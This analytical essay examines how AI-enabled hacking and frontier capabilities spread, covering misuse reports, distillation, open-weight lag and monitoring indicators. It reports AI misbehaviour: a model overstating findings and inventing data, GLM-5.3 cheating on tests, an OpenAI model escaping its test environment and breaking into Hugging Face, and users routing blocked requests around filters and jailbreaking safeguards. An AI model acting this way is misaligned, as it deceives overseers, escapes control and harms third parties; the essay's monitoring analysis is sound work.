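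In November, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it. Whether this was the first depends on how much human involvement a fully automated attack can include. Anthropic had already described operations in which AI agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision, but people had set the targets and reviewed the results.

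OpenAI's reports give a different impression of misuse. The contents page of its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, lists three entries on scams, four on covert influence operations, one on "virtual targeting" and none labelled as hacking. The companies may attract different users, but they may also look for different things or choose different cases to publish.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

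In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on organisations in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group connected Claude to open-source tools that security testers use. Claude ran the commands itself and decided what to try next.

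Some security researchers doubted the account, partly because Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that others could look for in their own networks. Anthropic had also acknowledged that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. The 2026 report includes such traces for many of its cases, listing addresses, domains and the names of malware. Outsiders still cannot check the conversations, and a company that sells an AI model has some interest in portraying it as powerful.

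Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The espionage group used 30 known attack techniques, and some accounts rated low risk used at least as many. The group stood out because it used an AI agent to link the techniques together, which a standard list of techniques does not record.

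Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. Unlike the Belfer index, which multiplies its components, this score adds them, so an account that produced working malware gets points even if nobody has found a victim. A high score therefore means that an account is worrying, but not that its attacks succeeded.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. For detection to explain all of it, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, compared with its chance of catching a low-risk one, would have had to grow about 2.5-fold:

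(56.1 / 43.9) ÷ (33.5 / 66.5) ≈ 2.5

An improvement that large in six months seems unlikely, and the sample could have changed. The 832 accounts are only the banned ones whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify.

### Accounts, actors and countries

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of actors. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and moved to another pool when Anthropic banned the first. Counting accounts can also understate the number of actors. An account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

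Stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid AI service, hide the user because the developer's records show the activity under the key owner's name. The activist who attacked European parties ran a month-long campaign on other people's keys.

Adding up the companies' reports would count some actors twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some attackers use different AI models at different points in an operation. Anthropic found a political campaign run through fake accounts in Kenya after OpenAI alerted it to an offender who kept returning to OpenAI's service.

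Estimates of AI adoption by country depend on knowing where users are, which some users hide. Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate what share of each country's working-age people use AI, starting from data on Microsoft's own products. The Anthropic Economic Index compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Moonshot reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Singapore is small, so automated traffic on that scale could noticeably raise its apparent use per person unless Anthropic removed it first. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location, which would put them in other countries' totals.

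Users may not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap access to "Claude" that connected customers to a different model. A survey of these customers would have recorded the wrong model in both cases.

### The distillation logs

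Anthropic's logs also contain evidence of distillation. Between May and July 2026, the company counted over 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Alibaba and over 23 million that it attributes to Moonshot. It also accuses Z.ai (Zhipu) of collecting answers to hacking puzzles from another American company's best model before releasing GLM-5.3. If that is right, distillation may be one reason GLM-5.3 came within a few months of the best closed models at hacking.

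The logs are not enough to determine whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model, as the American government alleges, because most of the requests Anthropic describes went to its Opus models. The number of exchanges is also only a rough measure of what the Chinese companies gained, because nobody outside them knows how much each answer improved their models.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, three American security agencies made a similar accusation in the same week. Their accusation is separate evidence only if they did not rely on the same companies' data. Poor Toulabi's audit examined this kind of question for weapons allegations.

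### Downloads and company use

Open-weight models have no central log of use, so analysts count downloads. These counts can overstate use, since an engineer may download a model, test it once and delete it, or an automated system may fetch the same files every day. They can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees, or rent access from a hosting service and download nothing.

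Reports of use by named companies are more reliable but cover only a few cases. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had found American startups and large companies adopting Chinese open-weight models, which were cheap and easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among others. These examples show that established companies trust Chinese models enough to build on them, but not what share of companies do so. They are also weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can answer customers' questions may not be good at hacking.

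### Incidents and recorded flaws

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases of harm involving AI, mainly from the press. Uneven press coverage therefore distorts them, as it does records of drone and cyber attacks. They also mix deliberate misuse with accidents involving ordinary products, so their totals could rise simply because more people use AI. They may also miss misuse that fails. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found drew little or no real audience, and journalists had little reason to write about it before Anthropic reported it.

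Researchers and software makers record software vulnerabilities on public lists. These lists gained more than 100,000 entries between the start of 2026 and mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck reported by the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

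Finding more flaws need not lead to more attacks, because many of the people who find them are defenders who report them to the maker for repair. An attacker needs only one way in, so more flaws add little for someone who already has enough. Many attackers don't need any flaws, and Anthropic's cases relied heavily on stolen passwords and deceptive emails.

Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled if attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws. That is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025 is under 700. The share for 2026 may also end up higher, since some recent flaws have not yet been exploited and some attacks have not yet come to light. But the number of exploited flaws does not show how many attacks or attackers there were, because a single spy or thousands of criminals can use the same flaw.

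Exploited zero-days rose more sharply. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If discoveries were independent and came at a steady rate of 11 per month, the chance of 22 or more in a given month would be about 0.2%. But discoveries are often linked, because one break-in may need several flaws, and defenders with better tools may also be noticing more attacks. Google has also reported finding a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. This supports a link with AI but does not show how much of August's increase AI caused.

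Counts of published attack code are poor evidence of capability. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting them would have greatly overstated the growth in attack capability.

### Why fewer reports could mean more misuse

The number of misusers that a company catches is roughly

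cases caught = N × s × d

where N is the number of people misusing AI, s is the share of them who use that company's service, and d is the chance that the company detects each one. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse AI in one year, 80% of them use the company's model, and it catches half of those. It then has 400 cases. The next year 1,500 people misuse AI, but only 40% use the company's model because the rest have moved to open-weight models on their own machines. The company still catches half and has 300 cases. Misuse has grown by 50% while the reported cases have fallen by a quarter.

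Some users have already moved part of their work to other companies' models. Anthropic describes a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude is not offered. The platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations. When Anthropic's filters began to block requests, the platform's developer added a feature that sent the sensitive ones to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic would then have received fewer sensitive requests, although the researchers were still making them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

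Some users run models locally, where no company can switch them off. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets, some of them in Taiwan, also ran a model on an internal network. The Russian-speaking attackers in Google's November report used locally hosted models as well as frontier ones. Google can find such cases because, as it explained in May, its reports draw on investigations of break-ins as well as records from its own model, Gemini. But those investigations depend on the traces attackers leave, and Otto reports that the new automated tools are noisy, which makes them easier to detect. A more careful attacker using a private model could avoid leaving evidence in either the break-in investigations or Gemini's records.

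In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system uses a model on the service's own computers to write reports on individuals. Anthropic stopped the design work by banning the consultant, but the system remains in use and its activity no longer appears in Anthropic's records.

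## Which indicators could track the spread of frontier AI

Anthropic's records covered the design of the Malian surveillance system but not its use, and a chip count would have covered neither. Tracking an AI capability requires different evidence to establish whether it is available, who can use it, and who is using it.

The table scores seven candidate indicators from 0 (useless) to 3 (good). A high score under "hard to game" means that developers, governments and offenders would struggle to distort the indicator. The last column scores the older record that most resembles each indicator.

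| Indicator | Question | Early warning | Covers non-state actors | Hard to game | Nearest older record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on unpublished tests of dangerous tasks | Is it available? | 2 | 2 | 2 | Missile flight tests: 3 |
| Developers and countries near the frontier | Is it available? | 2 | 1 | 1 | Makers of armed drones: 2 |
| Computing stocks | Will it be available? | 3 | 0 | 2 | Lists of latent nuclear states: 1 |
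| Cost and hardware needed for a dangerous task | Who can use it? | 2 | 3 | 2 | Crews and bases that drones need: 1 |
| Misuse reports | Who does? | 1 | 3 | 1 | Records of drone and cyber attacks: 2 |
| Downloads | Who does? | 1 | 1 | 0 | Totals of drone transfers: 1 |
| State units created to use AI | Who does? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Counts of cyber commands: 1 |

Adding up a row would repeat the mistake of the cyber power rankings, where one number hid why a state scored as it did.

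### Whether a capability is available

The lag gives defenders months of warning, so it scores 2, though it gives no warning of a capability that exists only in a developer's private model. It also scores 2 for non-state actors. A criminal gang can get public weights as easily as a government can, but test results don't show which gangs have them.

Unpublished tests are fairly hard to game because developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, but the scores can still mislead. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions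 in separate tests. A tester who checks only the final answer would credit the model with a skill it may not have. Developers can also lower a score deliberately, as Moonshot did by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

Flight-test records score 3 because they include nearly all ballistic launches and show when a missile first worked. They missed Saudi Arabia's imported missiles, which did not need testing. The lag measure would miss a stolen AI model in the same way.

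The number of developers near the frontier depends on the cutoff chosen. On Epoch AI's hacking scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3, three developers in two countries are within five points of the top score, but only two, both American, are within three. The top score also keeps rising, so the count could stay at three while many more developers pass the level that alarmed people in April. Counting developers above a fixed level would include them.

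This indicator gets 2 for warning because a new supplier appears before most of its customers do. Turkey's army had Bayraktar drones about five years before Turkish exports surged, so the indicator also gets 2 for its historical record. It gets 1 for non-state actors because it counts companies but not gangs, and 1 for gaming because developers can choose flattering benchmarks or keep their best model private.

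Computing stocks give the earliest warning. Epoch AI's satellite images showed crews clearing land at Huawei's Horinger site 20 months before the first building was running. Computing stocks don't help track small groups, because the 24 chips that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro are fewer than the margin of error for one data centre. A large site is hard to hide, but renting and smuggling can cause chips to be attributed to the wrong actor, so this indicator scores a 2. The equivalent nuclear indicator predicted poorly which states would build a weapon, since most states with the latent capability never did.

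### Who can use it

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the think tank CSIS, asks what a model can enable a particular actor to do. Cost is the most direct way to find out because it can be compared with what a gang or a small state could afford, so the indicator scores 3 for non-state actors.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that research using GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. Once the set-up worked, each successful attack cost about $1,000. An indicator should include both figures, because a gang starting from nothing might face a cost closer to the first, while one that obtained a finished set-up would pay the second. The team also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser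 and failed, though it warned that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Falling prices give some warning that a capability will spread. If the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured applied here, a task costing $100,000 today would cost $1,000 in about 22 months. Their rate comes from short questions with known answers, so the forecast is rough and the score is 2. Cost is moderately hard to game. A developer can sell access below cost, but gains little from distorting this number.

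Andrea and Mauro Gilli used a similar indicator in 2016 when they listed the crews, bases and satellites that drones require. It misled them because suppliers sold training and support along with the aircraft. Suppliers could likewise sell ready-made AI hacking services to customers who could not build their own.

The price of a single task is also an incomplete measure. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most criminal hacking, and that privately run AI agents could help at many stages. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that the unit of risk is the whole system, meaning the model, its tools and its freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the Firefox costs support it, since most of the money went on making the system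 around the model work.

### Who does use it

Misuse reports are the only indicator here that regularly names criminals and lone activists. They usually come late, so they score 1 for warning. Offenders can avoid appearing in them by moving to a private model, and companies choose which cases to publish. The older records of attacks had similar faults but still included far more armed groups with drones than lists of owners did.

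Online forums may give earlier notice. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions. Such claims are easy to make, though, so a boast on a forum should not count as use.

Such a record can also count the same incident twice if its compiler does not check for duplicates. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Booz Allen mentions suspected Chinese hackers using autonomous tools against several government organisations in an unnamed Asian country by mid-August. Both reports probably describe the same campaign.

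Downloads are a poor guide to dangerous use. CAISI found that one month after its release, the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking had about 10% of the downloads that DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age. Yet Kimi scored higher on the hacking benchmarks Cybench (40.0 to 16.7) and CVE-Bench (50.5 to 26.7). Download counts also don't show who is downloading, and anyone can inflate them. Totals of drone transfers had a similar weakness, since large orders from a few existing owners could look like spread.

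State units get the lowest scores because governments can create one by renaming an office, so a new unit is better evidence of what a government wants than of what it can do. France opened a defence AI agency in 2024, years after its armed forces had started AI projects, so the founding date would put first use too late. Craig's count of military cyber units, the closest precedent, was nearly twice the number of states suspected of sponsoring cyber operations.

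### One check of AISI's window

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by 4 to 7 months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, so by that estimate an open-weight equivalent should have appeared between October 2026 and January 2027. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and AISI found the model comparable to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

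That is a hit, but a weak one. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views. On the first, AISI's range is sound, and an open-weight equivalent arrives inside it 90% of the time. On the second, the lag is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 12 months, which puts the arrival inside a three-month window 30% of the time. After the hit, the probability of the first view is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

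If the next model missed the window, the probability would drop to 30%. The November release is somewhat better evidence against the 6-to-10-month lag that AISI measured through most of 2025, because that lag would have implied a release in December or later.

The result also depends on which closed model and which threshold the checker picks. Closed models first completed the network "The Last Ones" in April, which gives a window from August to November. Kimi K3 completed it once, but it came out at the end of July, just before that window, and a stricter threshold would not count a single success. The start date is also debatable, because Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. If the lag is measured from Mythos Preview in April, Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly seven months behind, at the very edge of the window.

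AISI did not make this forecast. It had warned in July that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The next test seemed to justify the warning. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A forecast based on that test alone would probably have predicted a longer wait than the one that followed. The three new networks were also different tests from those behind the July estimate, so judging the forecast correct depends on comparing two measurements that were not designed to be compared.

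### Proposals for monitoring

Most proposals so far ask developers or governments to disclose more. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for requiring domestic developers to report AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for protecting employees who speak up. These reports would fill the largest gap in data on the lag, which is what companies have built but not released. *The Closing Window* also says that work on how AI could cause disaster is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. A government could therefore receive all these reports and still not know which benchmark scores indicate danger.

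*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to monitor developers other than tracking their chips, including outside evaluations, inspections, auditors working inside companies, automated auditors, whistleblower channels and espionage. Only espionage and whistleblowers are likely to reveal much about a foreign developer that refuses to cooperate, and outsiders struggle to check the claims they produce. Poor Toulabi's audit of chemical weapons data illustrates the risk of adding such claims to a dataset without examining them.

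*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that world powers could start tracking the location of all AI chips early, because that would make secret data centres much less likely. It leaves open which capabilities countries should agree are too dangerous to spread. Every indicator of availability depends on the answer, because it determines which tests to run.

Analysts could track part of the spread through public sources, without anyone's permission. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how they could follow chip purchases in company filings, activity on sites that host models, and developers' forum reports of odd behaviour by AI agents. Language models would sort the material. The paper is mainly about AI systems escaping human control, but the same sources are relevant to the spread of AI capabilities, including access by extremist groups. According to the paper, public sources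 need support from other kinds of intelligence. The system would also have to recognise when many reports repeat a single claim.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an American standards body to test frontier models, with developers at first sharing them voluntarily up to 30 days before release. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the proposal with others from the industry and sees an emerging consensus for outside testing. The scheme would help measure the lag between closed and open-weight models, because testers could evaluate closed models weeks earlier than they can now. But measuring the lag also requires a date for open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly does not cover open-source ones. CAISI does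 test them, but usually after anyone can download them.

### Using the lag or lengthening it

Suppose defenders need D months to protect themselves after a closed model first shows a dangerous capability, and an open-weight equivalent arrives after L months. If D is larger than L,

months of exposure = D − L

If defenders need nine months to prepare (D) and an equivalent capability appears after a lag of five months (L), they are exposed for four months. Defenders can reduce D by preparing faster, or governments and developers can try to increase L by delaying that capability.

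The best argument for using the lag to repair flaws is that somebody will eventually publish an equivalent model, and a repaired flaw is no use to any attacker, including those nobody knows about. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Somebody must still write a fix for each flaw and users must install it, and the Firefox experiment showed that a published fix can guide attackers. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

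Small organisations may also gain from open-weight models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams instead of a few closed-model companies. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

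The best argument for lengthening the lag is that many potential victims cannot prepare faster. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. A longer lag helps the hospital even if the hospital does nothing. The lag also has to be lengthened before dangerous capabilities spread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concludes that containment becomes infeasible once they have proliferated.

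*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out how states could limit the spread of frontier AI, using nuclear non-proliferation as its model. It would keep AI chips with legitimate users, protect model weights and research ideas from theft, and build safeguards into models. But one uncooperative supplier can undo the effort, as North Korea did with missiles. In Commey's model of routes to a capability, closing one of five independent and equally fast routes raises an actor's average wait by only 25%, while closing one of two doubles it.

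Safeguards on open-weight models do not seem to add much time. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including screening of risky requests. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result fits AISI's experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task and then accepted it after a few more tries.

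Safeguards on closed models might help more if they keep answers about hacking out of the data that Chinese developers distil, as The Decoder suggests happened with Kimi K3. But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites GLM-5.1's hacking ability to dispute a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models cannot match the originals' full performance. If Lebovic is right, Chinese developers are adding skills of their own, which blocking those answers would not prevent. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the autumn also suggest this.

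The evidence is stronger for using the lag before frontier capabilities spread than for trying to lengthen it. Defenders have already used the lag to find flaws, whereas AISI's figures show no clear lengthening since July despite blocked requests and chip controls. Defenders should plan on about five months and not count on more. Lengthening the lag is still worth trying for the most dangerous capabilities, especially where the available preparations take years.

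### A design that someone could score

A workable monitoring scheme would begin with thresholds that stay the same. "As good as Mythos" is too vague. A usable threshold names the task, the budget, the number of attempts and the success rate. For example, an open-weight model passes if it completes AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro has finished, in at least three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

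The success rate matters because a single success can be due to chance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, but only about a 1% chance of three or more.

The budget matters even more. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that measured models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The study found that this measure has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth

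log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. That is more than any lag AISI has reported for 2026. Comparing models on different budgets could therefore create a lag or hide one.

The testers should also keep old tasks in use. AISI ran 70 of its 96 narrow tasks in July to compare new models with earlier ones, then checked that the full set gave the same matches. Outsiders cannot verify that unpublished tasks stayed the same. A tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the files at the start and release the tasks once they are too easy to be useful. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered them.

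Dated forecasts with probabilities come next. The table uses invented forecasts for the threshold above and supposes that an open-weight model passes it in May 2027. The last column is the Brier score.

| Open-weight model passes by | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| End of June 2027 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| End of December 2027 | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |

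The average score is 0.08, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. All three rows depend on one event, so telling skill from luck would require forecasts for many separate tasks. Each forecaster should also say how the probabilities would change if developers stopped publishing weights or removed hacking material from training. Otherwise, if such measures delayed the spread, the original forecast would look like a false alarm.

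Each result needs a published coding note that gives the date the weights appeared, who ran the test, which company hosted the model, whether its safeguards were on, and what the tester could not determine. CAISI puts much of its method in appendices. For a misuse report, the note should identify who first observed the case. Corrections should leave the old version in place. Booz Allen reprinted its original report unchanged and put new rankings in an addendum, so readers can see what it believed at each date.

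More than one government should run the tests, since the weapons data missed programmes in friendly countries. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 in October and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If Japanese, British and American testers ran the same tasks on the same budget, conflicting results would reveal an error in someone's method. They should test American open-weight models as strictly as Chinese ones.

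The compilers would keep separate forecasts and scores for cost, computing stocks and misuse reports. They could drop any indicator whose forecasts repeatedly missed events that another record later confirmed.
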